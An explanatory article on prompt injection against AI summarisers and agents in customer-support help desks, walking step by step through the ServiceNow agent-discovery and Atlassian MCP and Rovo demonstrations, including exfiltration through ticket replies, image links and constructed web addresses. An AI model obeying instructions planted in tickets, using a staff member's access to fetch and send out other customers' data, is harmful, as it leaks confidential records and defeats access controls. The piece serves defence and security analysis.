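# AI summaries of customer-support tickets and the leaking of confidential data through planted instructions

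## How text in a support ticket can become an instruction to the AI that summarises it

Companies usually answer customers through a help desk system, a program that opens a record, called a ticket, for each request. The ticket holds the customer's messages and attachments, the support staff's replies, and private notes that staff write for one another. A difficult ticket can run to dozens of messages over several weeks, and an employee who takes it over partway through has to read them all before answering. To reduce this reading, many companies now use a ticket summariser, an AI tool that reads the ticket and writes a short account of it for staff, for another system or for the customer.

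The customer writes much of the text that the summariser processes. A summariser runs on a large language model, a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives, and such models tend to act on requests wherever they appear in that text. Someone who wants other people's data can open a ticket that includes a sentence meant for the model, such as a request to look up another customer's record and copy it into the reply. Such a sentence is called a planted instruction, and an attack in which it changes what the model does is called a prompt injection. Models differ in how often they follow these instructions. In 2025, researchers showed that summarising one ticket in ServiceNow, a widely used business platform, could expose another ticket.

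### What a ticket contains and who writes it

*Ticket comments*, a reference for programmers from the large help desk vendor Zendesk, describes a ticket as a series of comments by the requester who opened it, collaborators and support staff. Each comment has its author's ID number, a time, the text, any attachments, and a setting that makes it public or an internal note. A ticket can hold up to 5,000 comments, and each comment can run to 64 kilobytes, roughly ten thousand words of English, so an outsider has plenty of room to plant instructions.

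The record also contains hints about how far to trust each comment. Zendesk flags a comment if the author was not signed in, if the author was not part of the conversation, or if the message might not have come from the user named as its author. It also flags private comments that a customer created, so the label "private" does not guarantee that an employee wrote the text. These flags are in the metadata, not the comment text, so a summariser receives them only if its developer passes them on.

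Becoming the author of a ticket is usually easy. Zendesk's *Can the help center remain publicly accessible* describes three settings:

- Open: anyone can submit a ticket anonymously, without signing in.
- Closed: only users whom the company has added to its account can submit one, after signing in.
- Restricted: only people with email addresses from approved domains can.

GitLab's *End users*, a page in the software company's public handbook, lists "Anybody can submit tickets" as enabled. A good reason for such a setting is that people who are locked out of their accounts can't log in to ask for help.

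In March 2026 Zendesk (2026) began requiring anonymous users of the web form to click a link in an email before their request becomes an active ticket. Companies can turn the check off, and it does not cover tickets that arrive by email. Zendesk designed it to stop spam, and it confirms only that the sender controls an email address, so an attacker can easily pass it with a throwaway mailbox.

### From request to finished summary

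Zendesk offers a recipe for developers who want to build their own summariser. A script takes a ticket number, fetches all the public comments and joins them into one chronological transcript. It should then blank anything that looks like a card number or a password, because ticket comments "routinely contain sensitive customer data". Next, it sends the transcript to a model with an instruction to write three bullet points covering the customer's issue, the steps taken so far and the next required action. Finally, it posts the answer on the ticket as an internal note. The recipe does not include the trust flags, so a script that follows it exactly would lose them when it joins the comments.

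Zendesk's ready-made summariser works similarly. It is on by default and summarises the public comments in up to 100 words. An administrator can tick a box to include internal notes. The summary may also cover what the customer typed to a chatbot before a person took over. When an employee refreshes a summary, Zendesk stores it in a ticket field. It can then be used in reports, ticket lists, other programs and macros, which are prepared texts or actions that staff apply with a click. A summary can therefore reach people who never viewed the ticket, and it reaches the customer if a macro puts it into a reply.

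In both designs, the model only takes in text and produces text. Its context is all the text it has when it answers: the rules set by the operator (the company that runs the AI tool), the request, the ticket and anything fetched along the way. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text) that go into the model.

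More ambitious products also give the model tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching tickets, querying a database, opening a web address or sending an email. The model writes out the name of the function and the values to use, the surrounding software runs it, and the result goes back into the context. A model that chooses and calls tools over several steps is an agent, or in Anthropic's short version, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". (Help desk vendors also call their human staff agents, which makes their manuals confusing on this point.)

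Connecting an AI application to company data used to take custom work for every source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented a common standard, MCP: a company exposes its data through an MCP server, and any AI application that follows the standard can connect to it as a client. This makes it easy to give an AI that reads tickets access to a customer database and a mailbox as well. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) built agents with similar combinations of tools for a joint test by the Singaporean and Korean AI safety institutes. Their technical support agent diagnosed problems from ticket history and escalated them to engineers, with access to a database, a file store, email and a calendar.

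### One sequence of text

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of a ticket about an invoice, and the customer has planted an instruction in it. The context might then look like this, with the planted text in paraphrase:

| Part | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rules | The company | Summarise support tickets for our staff in three sentences. Leave out data about other customers. |
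| Request | An employee | Summarise ticket 5120. |
| Ticket, first message | The customer | My March invoice charges me for two licences and I only have one. |
| Ticket, second message | The customer | *(A sentence addressed to the summariser, asking it to find another customer's invoices and include them.)* |
| Ticket, internal note | Another employee | Refund approved, waiting for finance. |

The columns are for human readers. The software joins the pieces from top to bottom into one sequence of tokens, and the model continues that sequence. Developers mark the pieces with role labels, which show where the operator's rules end and where the user's message or a tool's output begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the labels are also meant to set priority. The operator's rules should take precedence over the user's message, and the model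 should treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text they enclose.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which every instruction has an authority level and the model is instructed to prioritise by level. Whether the model does so depends on its training, which gives it a tendency, possibly a strong one, to follow the ranking. An operating system, by contrast, checks file permissions on every access and refuses any access that fails the check.

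Ye and his co-authors tested how well a model's internal states reflect the role labels on its text. They trained classifiers on those states, using identical passages wrapped in different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When applied to injected text, the classifiers reported the role that the text imitated instead of the one on its label. In 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction) rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The researchers ran these attacks themselves, so the figures are a poor guide to how often any given help desk would leak data. But they suggest why a label around the ticket is a weak defence. The customer's second message in the table may succeed just by sounding like the request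 above it.

Tickets are also difficult to summarise safely because they consist largely of requests: refund this, check that, send me a copy of my contract. A web page about gardening contains few requests, so a cautious model could treat any it finds there as suspect. A good summary of a ticket has to report the customer's requests, so the summariser cannot ignore them all. It has to distinguish requests meant for the company from requests meant for the summariser, even though both are worded in the same way.

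### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was told to translate a sentence but instead followed an instruction in the sentence to write something else. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might contain such tricks did not help. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, saw that the flaw mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions to text from strangers. He gave the flaw its name and used it to make the model print its entire prompt. A few days later, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's automatic reply bot say things its owners had not intended.

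In those examples the attacker writes to the model, which is called direct prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the model but leaves text where the model will probably process it for someone else, such as in a web page, email or code library. The researchers demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they had built. The Bing sidebar could summarise the page a user had open, and instructions on that page worked even when the user could not see them. The possible consequences they listed included theft of personal data and summaries falsified to suit the attacker.

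Tickets fit the pattern closely, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists them alongside web pages, documents and emails as places where planted instructions can hide. The attacker only has to send a message, and doesn't need to know for certain that the company uses a summariser. An employee then triggers the attack by requesting a summary. A customer who types an instruction to a support chatbot is attempting a direct injection. If that conversation becomes a ticket and an employee has it summarised, the same instruction becomes an attempted indirect injection against a different model with different access.

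People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is getting a model to break its maker's rules, typically by producing content it should refuse. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who make this mistake dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, when it puts their own and their customers' data at risk.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

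Willison named prompt injection after an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a username, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change the command, and the database will run the changed version. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command with an empty slot and the username separately. The database then treats the username only as a value, whatever it contains.

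In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A variant of GPT-3 already had two such inputs, but instructions in the data input still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought an equivalent of the parameterised query would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the architecture language models had at the time.

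In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning based on the same doubt, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, grants that the two attacks look alike because in both, a system handles data as instructions. SQL injection became known in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time a great many websites used SQL and few of them had dealt with the risk. He fears that companies are repeating this mistake by building language models into everything and leaving protection until later.

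The comparison with SQL injection fails when it comes to the cure. In a database, commands and values are different kinds of thing, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Filters, special training and markers around the data all try to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. They can lower an attack's odds of success. But a developer who accepts the SQL analogy will look for a single, complete fix, install something that resembles it, and then treat the ticket as harmless.

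David C prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is the security term for a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that companies should reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and should look for another technology where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He thinks there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will come. Nobody has proved this, but someone installing a ticket summariser today would need much the same precautions if it were proved.

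### The three conditions of a leak

A model can obey a planted instruction without leaking anything. Willison argues in a 2025 essay that an attacker can easily get private data from a system that combines three things, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to the data, exposure to text that outsiders control, and some way to send information out.

A ticket summariser has to read text written by outsiders, so the builder can only decide on the other two.

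Private data includes more than the customer database, and a fair amount of it sits in or around the ticket itself:

- Other customers' tickets, if the model can search them or if the software fetches similar cases as background.
- Internal notes, in which staff record troubleshooting details, escalations and messages to colleagues.
- Credentials. Customers and staff paste passwords and access keys into tickets to get a problem solved quickly. Automatic redaction catches the strings that look like secrets, and some secrets look like ordinary words.
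- Customer records such as addresses, orders and payments, which an agent reaches through its tools.
- The operator's rules. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), these hold rules of behaviour, operational limits and in many cases credentials. Someone extracted the full rules of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, including its internal codename, Sydney.

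So even a summariser without any tools has something to give away, namely its rules and whatever notes the operator chose to include.

Models also sometimes mishandle such data when nobody is attacking them. Baek and his co-authors gave three agents 12 routine tasks, several of them in customer support, with no planted instructions. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Some fetched information the task did not need or disclosed it to the wrong recipients, often while still completing the task.

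The remaining condition is an exit route, a way for data to reach the attacker. A help desk is designed to send messages to outsiders, so it already has several, including ticket replies, email notifications and any tool that contacts a web address. Less obviously, if the window that shows the summary also loads images, the model can insert an image whose address points to the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The employee's browser requests the image automatically, and the data appears in the server's log. A link with the data in its address does the same once somebody clicks it.

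Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers reported leaks of this type between 2023 and 2025, and writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. His *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* applies the same reasoning to a database connection. In read-only mode, an agent can no longer write what it has found into a record that the attacker can open. These fixes are effective, but they leave the model as open to planted instructions as before, and the next tool someone connects may give data a new way out.

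### Whose permissions the summariser uses

Help desk systems control access. Customers can see the public comments on their own tickets, while employees can see many customers' tickets and the internal notes. If the attacker queried the database for another customer's invoices, the database would reject the query.

The summariser gets around this refusal without breaking any rule. It runs with the access of the employee who asks for the summary, or with a service account whose access may be wider still, but the customer writes the text that steers it. When that text leads the model to request another customer's invoices, the database confirms that the account may see them and returns them. Each check works correctly, but it tests only whether the account may see the record, not who prompted the request.

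Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, state the general principle that permission to publish content does not include authority to direct another person's agent. Their experiments concern sellers who steer an assistant's product recommendations, not data theft, but the same principle applies to support tickets. A company that invites the public to write tickets agrees to read them, but does not mean to let the people who write them use a staff account.

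The standard answer in computer security is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. A program summarising one ticket needs access only to that ticket, so an agent that can search all tickets has too much access. David C endorses a stricter version, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A summariser with a customer's message in its context could then do only what that customer could do.

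Customers may not read internal notes, so the rule, taken literally, means that a model that reads a customer's messages should not read the notes either. The box that adds notes to Zendesk's summaries would then have to stay unticked. Zendesk offers the option because notes record what colleagues have already tried, and much of a summary's purpose is to pass that on to the next employee. A company that ticks the box accepts the first two conditions and depends on the third, so it has to make sure that no summary containing notes reaches the customer, whether in a reply, through a macro or in the address of an image.

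## ServiceNow, 2025: summarising one ticket exposed another

In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, showed how an instruction planted in one ServiceNow ticket could expose another. He created a user account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to file a ticket containing the instruction. When an administrator had an AI agent process that ticket, the agent's software used the administrator's access to copy the text of another ticket into the first, where the user could read it.

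This was a demonstration in which Costello set up both sides himself. The AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, a profile of ServiceNow's product in a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists the work as risk research rather than an incident. AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a product, built by Costello, that monitors such agents. But ServiceNow did not dispute that the attack worked, and told Costello that the behaviour was intended.

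### The test step by step

Tickets in ServiceNow often come from a company's own employees, who report faults to the IT department. The user in the test could represent such an employee or someone who has stolen an employee's login.

Costello used two agents that ship with Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product (renamed ServiceNow Otto in 2026). The categorising agent summarises a ticket from several of its fields. The record agent can read, create and change tickets and other task records. He made both available in a chat assistant that only the administrator could use.

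The attacker planted the instruction in the ticket's description. In it, the attacker told the agent that it had to copy another ticket's description before it could finish its own task, and suggested that it ask other agents for help. The attacker could not open that other ticket, which the table calls the target.

| Step | What happened | Whose permissions applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker filed a ticket with a planted instruction. | The attacker's |
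| 2 | The administrator set the categorising agent to work on it. | The administrator's |
| 3 | The categorising agent read the description, including the planted instruction. | The administrator's |
| 4 | ServiceNow's software looked for an agent that could do the copying and found the record agent. | The administrator's; the search itself depended only on how the company had set up its agents |
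| 5 | The record agent read the target ticket. | The administrator's (the attacker's would have failed here) |
| 6 | The record agent wrote the target's text into the attacker's ticket. | The administrator's |
| 7 | The attacker opened their own ticket and read it. | The attacker's |

The data leaked through a text field in a ticket. None of it left ServiceNow by email or over the web, so blocking both would not have prevented the leak.

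AppOmni reports that more complex instructions had more harmful results. In one scenario, the agents gave the attacker's account the administrator role. On a system with outgoing email, Costello could also get the agents to send the contents of records to an outside address. The possible damage depends on the tools of all the agents that the first one can reach.

AppOmni does not report an attack success rate, how many attempts Costello needed, or which model the agents ran on. For the attack to work, the attacker has to name a target ticket, and someone with wide access has to run the agent on the ticket that contains the planted instructions. Naming a target may not be hard, because the two tickets in the test had consecutive numbers and anyone who files a ticket can count backwards from its number.

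### How one agent recruits another

ServiceNow lets agents call each other so that a request does not fail just because it reached the wrong one. A component called the AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns them tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. According to AppOmni, most administrators don't know that either component exists.

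The search depended on three settings, all of which were on by default in 2025:

- **A model that supports agent discovery**, which is ServiceNow's term for finding and calling other agents. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM, which was the default, and a model from OpenAI on Microsoft's cloud. Both supported discovery.
- **Membership of the same team.** ServiceNow automatically put agents into one team if a company deployed them to the same chat assistant.
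- **A "discoverable" mark on the agent.** ServiceNow applied it whenever someone published an agent.

These defaults let the categorising agent change records without anyone having to decide that it should. An administrator who inspected that agent alone would have found it fairly harmless. But it could also reach the tools of every discoverable agent in its team, and that reach grew each time a colleague published another agent to the same assistant.

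The attack also needs tools that run without human approval. It is less clear whether this was the default. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reported that the attack works in the platform's default setup. But ServiceNow's developer reference, *AiAgent (sn_aia_agent)*, lists approval as the default for tools that developers add to an agent. ServiceNow's own agents may ship with different settings, and AppOmni does not say whether Costello changed them. Developers may also not keep the default. In the reference's complete example, all four tools run without approval, including one that writes new records to the database.

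ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test. Its current product for this, Now Assist Guardian, uses a small language model to look for injections, offensive content and sensitive topics, according to ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* (2026). Help desk staff routinely read one ticket and update another, so a request to do this contains little that a filter could recognise as an attack.

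### ServiceNow's response

When Costello reported the behaviour, ServiceNow's security team replied that it was intended. The company updated its documentation to explain the risks of these settings more clearly, and TechRadar reported that it would make no other changes. Costello also described the behaviour to The Hacker News as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", and found it alarming for that reason.

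In October 2025, AppOmni found another ServiceNow flaw, which let people without a login impersonate real users. CyberScoop reported that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that on 30 October ServiceNow deployed fixes to most of the systems it hosts. The company said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. ServiceNow released no such patch for the ticket attack, so each customer had to learn about the settings and change them itself.

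ServiceNow's argument is reasonable, because no access check failed, customers can change all the settings involved, and agents would be less useful if they could never call each other. But ServiceNow chose the defaults, and it grouped agents automatically, often without customers realising it. If customers are responsible for that setting, ServiceNow should have made its default safe.

### Human approval

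AppOmni's main recommendation is to use what ServiceNow calls supervised mode, in which a person has to confirm an action before the agent carries it out. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can change records or send email, and expects it to reduce the risk drastically. ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026) also suggests it for sensitive or critical actions. AppOmni reports no test of the attack with supervised mode switched on, so how much it helps is a matter of judgement.

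If all the record agent's tools had required approval, the administrator, who had asked for a category, would first have been asked to approve reading another ticket. That is odd, and an attentive person might stop there. The next request, to update the description of the attacker's ticket, would look much more normal because the administrator is already working on that ticket.

Many companies would probably require approval only for tools that write, since reading a record changes nothing. The administrator would then see only the write request, which would look normal. To catch the attack, they would need to see the exact text the agent was about to write, not just the tool's name and the ticket number, and recognise that the text came from someone else's ticket.

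Reviewers also get tired. Suppose a hypothetical help desk handles 300 tickets a day with two approvals per ticket, and one ticket in 30,000 contains a planted instruction. Staff would answer 600 requests a day and see an attack about once in 100 days, after some 60,000 harmless requests. At five seconds per request, approvals would take 50 minutes a day. At a minute per request, which is closer to the time needed to compare a change with the ticket behind it, they would take ten hours. On any busy help desk, the more actions need approval, the less time staff have for each, and they spend nearly all of that time on harmless requests.

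Staff are more likely to approve proposals without reading them when the agent is usually right, because doing so almost always turns out well. ServiceNow's dashboard for supervised mode shows how closely the AI's proposed solutions matched what staff finally did. In August 2026, ServiceNow moved the share of proposals with "80% or higher similarity" to the top of the dashboard (ServiceNow, 2026). A high figure may mean that the proposals are good or that staff have stopped checking them, and a manager can't tell which from the dashboard.

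The reviewer may also know too little to judge an action. Companies can set agents to start automatically when a ticket or email arrives, in which case the person approving the action didn't request the task and knows less about what it should involve. The message content shown to the reviewer may also differ from what the model receives.

Approval works best for actions that are rare and easy to understand. An administrator who wants a ticket categorised would very likely refuse a request to make the ticket's author an administrator. An email to an unknown address should stand out too, at least on a help desk where agents seldom send any. For routine updates, it is safer to take the tool away from agents that read outsiders' text, or to have ordinary software limit which records the tool can access. OpenAI similarly advises companies that untrusted content alone should not authorise consequential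 actions, and that access controls should hold even when the agent is mistaken.

An administrator can also override these approvals with one setting, which makes any agent with at least one autonomous tool run all its tools autonomously, including those marked for approval. Staff who are tired of confirming actions have a reason to ask for it. The override was off by default at the time of the test and still off by default in the December 2025 edition of ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025).

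### Separate teams and monitoring

Putting the agents in separate teams would have stopped the attack at step 4. The Orchestrator searches only within the team, so the categorising agent could not have recruited a record agent outside its own team. Separation is the more reliable remedy for this particular attack because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

Separating the agents has limits, as AppOmni acknowledges, because an attacker can still use a planted instruction to do whatever the remaining agents in the team can do. Some agents have to work together. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI in Now Assist for ITSM* (2025) places the categorising agent in a workflow with agents that identify the affected service and link the ticket to related major incidents. That workflow has to read other records and change the ticket, so a company cannot remove every useful tool from the team. The separation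 also has to be maintained, because someone who publishes a new agent to the same assistant may undo it without noticing.

Monitoring means comparing the task a person requested with the tools the agents used. In Costello's test the difference was plain, since categorising a ticket does not require copying another ticket's description into it. But an alert after step 6 comes too late to keep the text secret, because the attacker only has to open the ticket before somebody removes the text. Monitoring can still show which data leaked and stop a second attempt. ServiceNow keeps records for 13 months of each tool an agent runs.

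ServiceNow's built-in alerts would probably have missed the attack. The Zurich edition of ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025) lists thresholds for slow responses and sudden jumps in usage. It also describes a switch for runaway agents, which is triggered when at least 25 records each set off an agent five times within one observation window. By default, the switch only issues a warning. These alerts are useful against faulty loops and unexpected bills, but copying one ticket falls far below all the thresholds. To catch such a copy, a company needs rules about which tools belong to which task, either its own or from a product such as AppOmni's.

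### What has changed since

ServiceNow never treated the attack as a bug to fix, but some of the settings behind it have changed. In July 2026 the company replaced Now LLM as the default model for its IT help desk agents with small models from other companies. The new default does not appear to have ended agent discovery. In December 2025 ServiceNow had added a mode for cases where one agent needs another's help, according to its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* (2025). Neither the December nor the July release notes mention a change to the automatic grouping of agents into teams.

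The "discoverable" mark has changed more. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* (2026) describes it as a switch that administrators can set for each agent. In August 2026 ServiceNow fixed an issue that had left its built-in IT help desk agents "unintentionally discoverable". Those agents include the categorising agent, so the fix may have removed one of the conditions for Costello's attack. The release notes do not mention AppOmni or agents that customers build themselves. One of that month's releases also fixed a flaw that had let any logged-in user start agents meant only for certain roles.

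Since January 2026, ServiceNow has automatically switched on ticket summaries and the general "AI agents" feature for new customers and for existing customers who had never changed those settings. ServiceNow's *Now Assist skills, agents, and agentic workflows on by default* (2026) does not list the two agents from the test.

Agents still run by default with the permissions of the person who starts them. But since December 2025, as ServiceNow employee Victor Chen explains, administrators have had to choose which of that person's roles an agent may use. Leaving out the administrator role should prevent an agent from making an attacker an administrator. It would do less to prevent the copying, because an agent that works on tickets needs a role that can read and change them, and on most help desks that role covers everyone's tickets.

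## Atlassian, 2025 and 2026: support tickets handled with a staff member's access

The attacker in Costello's ServiceNow test had a login, but in June 2025 three researchers at the network security company Cato Networks showed that an outsider without one could also get confidential data. Posing as a customer, they filed a support ticket containing a planted instruction. When a support engineer used an AI model to work on the ticket, the model copied details of other tickets into a reply that the researchers could read.

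They tested Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product. Atlassian also makes Jira, for tracking work, and Confluence, for internal documents. Customers file tickets through a web portal and read the replies there. In August 2026 the security firms PromptArmor and Varonis separately published ways of getting internal data out of Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. All three cases were demonstrations. The firms all sell security products, and none reports a real theft.

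### An outsider's text and an engineer's login

In May 2025 Atlassian released an MCP server, which lets AI programs from other companies read and change a customer's Jira and Confluence data. The engineer in the demonstration used it with Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, outline the attack. More detail comes from PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, which reproduces an entry in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue classes the case as an exercise and gives roughly these steps:

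1. The researchers filed a ticket containing the planted instruction.
2. The engineer asked Claude to help resolve the ticket, as part of the normal routine.
3. Claude read the ticket, followed the instruction, and used one of the server's tools to collect the details of other tickets.
4. Claude used another tool to post those details as a reply to the researchers' ticket.
5. The researchers read the reply on the customer portal.

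The researchers never connected to the MCP server, which requires a login that outsiders do not have. The engineer had one, and Claude worked with the engineer's access. The attacker only had to get text into a ticket that the engineer's program would later fetch. Waizel and colleagues describe the engineer as a proxy who unknowingly carried out the attacker's instructions.

Tighter control over who connects to the server would therefore not have helped. By October 2025 Atlassian let administrators list the web domains whose AI tools may connect, although connections that use an API token (a password for programs) are exempt. The list blocks AI programs that a company has not approved, but a company might well approve the program in Cato's demonstration, which received the harmful text through the help desk.

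Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the outsider as "gaining full access". Cato's phrase, "privileged access", is more accurate because the attacker can reach only what the engineer is allowed to see, and only through the functions the server offers. On many help desks, that still includes every customer's tickets.

Cato also found many companies' service portals with a single Google search. The results don't show which companies let an AI program work on the tickets, so an attacker would have to guess which ones are vulnerable. But filing a ticket is free, so the attacker could try many companies.

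### The reply as the exit route

Ticket replies are meant to reach the outsider, so the attacker doesn't need a web server to collect the data, and the model doesn't need a tool for sending email or opening web pages. A firewall that blocks unknown websites would not have stopped the attack, because the engineer's program contacted only Atlassian, as it normally does.

The reply does leave a trace, since anyone on the staff who opens the ticket afterwards can see other customers' details in it.

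Willison (2025) pointed out that Atlassian's server had all three parts of his "lethal trifecta" by itself, since it could read private data, take in text from outsiders and post replies to them. He found it hard to see what Atlassian could fix, because he considers any server with that combination "insecure by design". He advised stopping the server from posting replies that an attacker might see, at least until a person has confirmed them.

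Cato recommends a broader rule, which its own product can enforce, that blocks or raises an alert on any call to a remote MCP tool that creates, adds or edits something. Either measure would have stopped the demonstration at step 4. They would barely affect a ticket summariser, because it only has to read, and the engineer can see the summary in the AI program's own window. A company that also wants the model to answer customers would need someone to check each reply, or would have to give up the feature.

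Cato's broader rule would also cover a second attack, which the researchers describe but did not carry out. The attacker takes over a business partner's email account and files a feature request that contains a planted instruction. When a product manager answers the request with an AI template, the instruction makes the model add a comment to every open Jira ticket, with a link to a fake Confluence page that infects an employee's computer.

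The model in this scenario can do damage without reading anything confidential, because it can write under the name of someone colleagues trust. The last step is the least likely to work, because opening a web page does not normally install malware unless the browser has a flaw or the employee downloads something. The earlier steps require a model that can find tickets and comment on them, which is little more than the demonstration required.

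### What Cato does not report

Cato published a short article and a video but didn't report how many attempts the attack took, so its success rate is unknown. Cato identified the model only as Claude Sonnet, without a version, which makes it hard to tell whether a current model would behave the same way.

The scope of the engineer's request is also unclear. Cato lists summarising a ticket among the actions that can trigger the attack, but according to the catalogue, the engineer wanted help resolving the ticket. Looking at similar tickets and posting a reply are reasonable steps in resolving a ticket, but a summary requires neither, so a model asked only for a summary might be more likely to detect that something is wrong. The demonstration is therefore better evidence about AI programs that handle tickets than about those that only summarise them.

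Cato also does not say whether the program asked for approval before each tool call. If it did, the engineer must have approved a reply full of other people's tickets, and the remedy would be to make such requests easier to read. If it did not, the remedy would be to turn approval on.

These gaps limit what the demonstration shows about how often such an attack would work. They matter less to Willison's objection, which is about the tools. The same program could both read other tickets and reply to an outsider, and only the model's judgement (and perhaps the engineer's) could have stopped it from doing one after the other.

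### Atlassian's advice to MCP customers

In a note to customers, Atlassian calls connecting AI programs to its products through MCP "a customer-elected action" and suggests some precautions. It admits that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". Its examples of where an attacker might hide one are a document and a web page, and it doesn't mention support tickets. The main precautions are:

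- **Least privilege.** Give the AI only the access and tools it needs.
- **Human review.** Require clear approvals before any action that changes data.
- **Supply-chain controls.** Check where every tool comes from and watch for unexpected changes to it.
- **Audit and monitoring.** Log what the AI does and look for anything unusual.

This is sound advice, but only part of it applies to a planted instruction in a ticket. Supply-chain controls protect against a malicious or altered MCP server, but the server in Cato's demonstration was Atlassian's own and worked as intended. A log would have helped staff find the leak afterwards. Only least privilege and human review could have prevented it, and Atlassian leaves both to the customer. Atlassian announces no change to the server in the note.

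Atlassian has a better case than ServiceNow for holding customers responsible, because a company has to connect an outside AI program before this can happen. But Atlassian offers a single server that can both read a company's tickets and reply to customers, and it advertised the server as keeping data "secure and within permissioned boundaries". The demonstration stayed within those boundaries, since the engineer had permission to read the tickets and to reply.

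The wording of the advice on human review also leaves a gap. A company that followed it would have had a chance to stop Cato's attack, because posting a reply changes data. But few people would think to require approval for opening a web page, which changes nothing in Jira or Confluence. PromptArmor used that action against Rovo a year later.

### How Rovo sent out data by opening a web page

Rovo answers questions and carries out tasks using data from a company's Jira and Confluence and from connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. According to The Hacker News (2026), it is on by default in Atlassian's Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans, so a company may be using it without having decided to.

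In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, an employee asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets and uploads a file called "Backlog Guide", which contains a hidden instruction planted by an attacker. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the task requires. It then adds the text it found to the end of a web address on the attacker's site and opens that address. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the site's log. Rovo never asks for approval, and if the employee returns to the chat later, they see the suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft.

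The trick works like an image whose address contains stolen data. The site's server receives the whole address and usually records it, even if no such page exists. Many servers accept addresses of about 8,000 characters, which is enough for most tickets, and a model can open several addresses in a row. So a tool that seems only to read the web can also send data to anyone who owns a website.

PromptArmor blames the lack of any check on addresses that Rovo constructs itself. A stricter tool could open only addresses that already appear, character for character, in the user's message, a document or a list of search results. An address that the attacker wrote beforehand can't contain data the attacker has not yet seen. The attacker could still plant one address for each letter and have the model spell out a password by opening the matching addresses in order, but this would be slower and would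 produce a long, odd series of requests that a company would have a better chance of noticing.

### Whether a ticket would work as well as a file

PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of the planted instruction, but it demonstrated the attack only with the uploaded file, which is not quite equivalent. An employee who uploads a guide and asks Rovo to organise tickets probably wants Rovo to follow the guide, so there is some reason for a model to obey instructions in the guide but none for it to obey those in a customer's ticket. Rovo would also have to find that ticket in its search, whereas it is certain to read an uploaded file.

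On the other hand, organising tickets means reading many of them, and Cato had already succeeded with an instruction in a ticket, although with a different AI program. A ticket would also save the attacker from having to persuade an employee to download a file and give it to Rovo. PromptArmor calls its attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to supply the file and make a request. With a ticket, the employee would only have to do their normal work.

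In April 2026, about six weeks before PromptArmor reported its finding to Atlassian, a volunteer on Atlassian's user forum posted *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* (Colon, 2026). The volunteer answered "No", reasoning that Rovo treats malicious text in a file as data and cannot bypass a user's permissions. PromptArmor's result contradicts the first reason. The second is correct but does not prevent the leak, because the employee in the demonstration was allowed to see everything that Rovo sent out.

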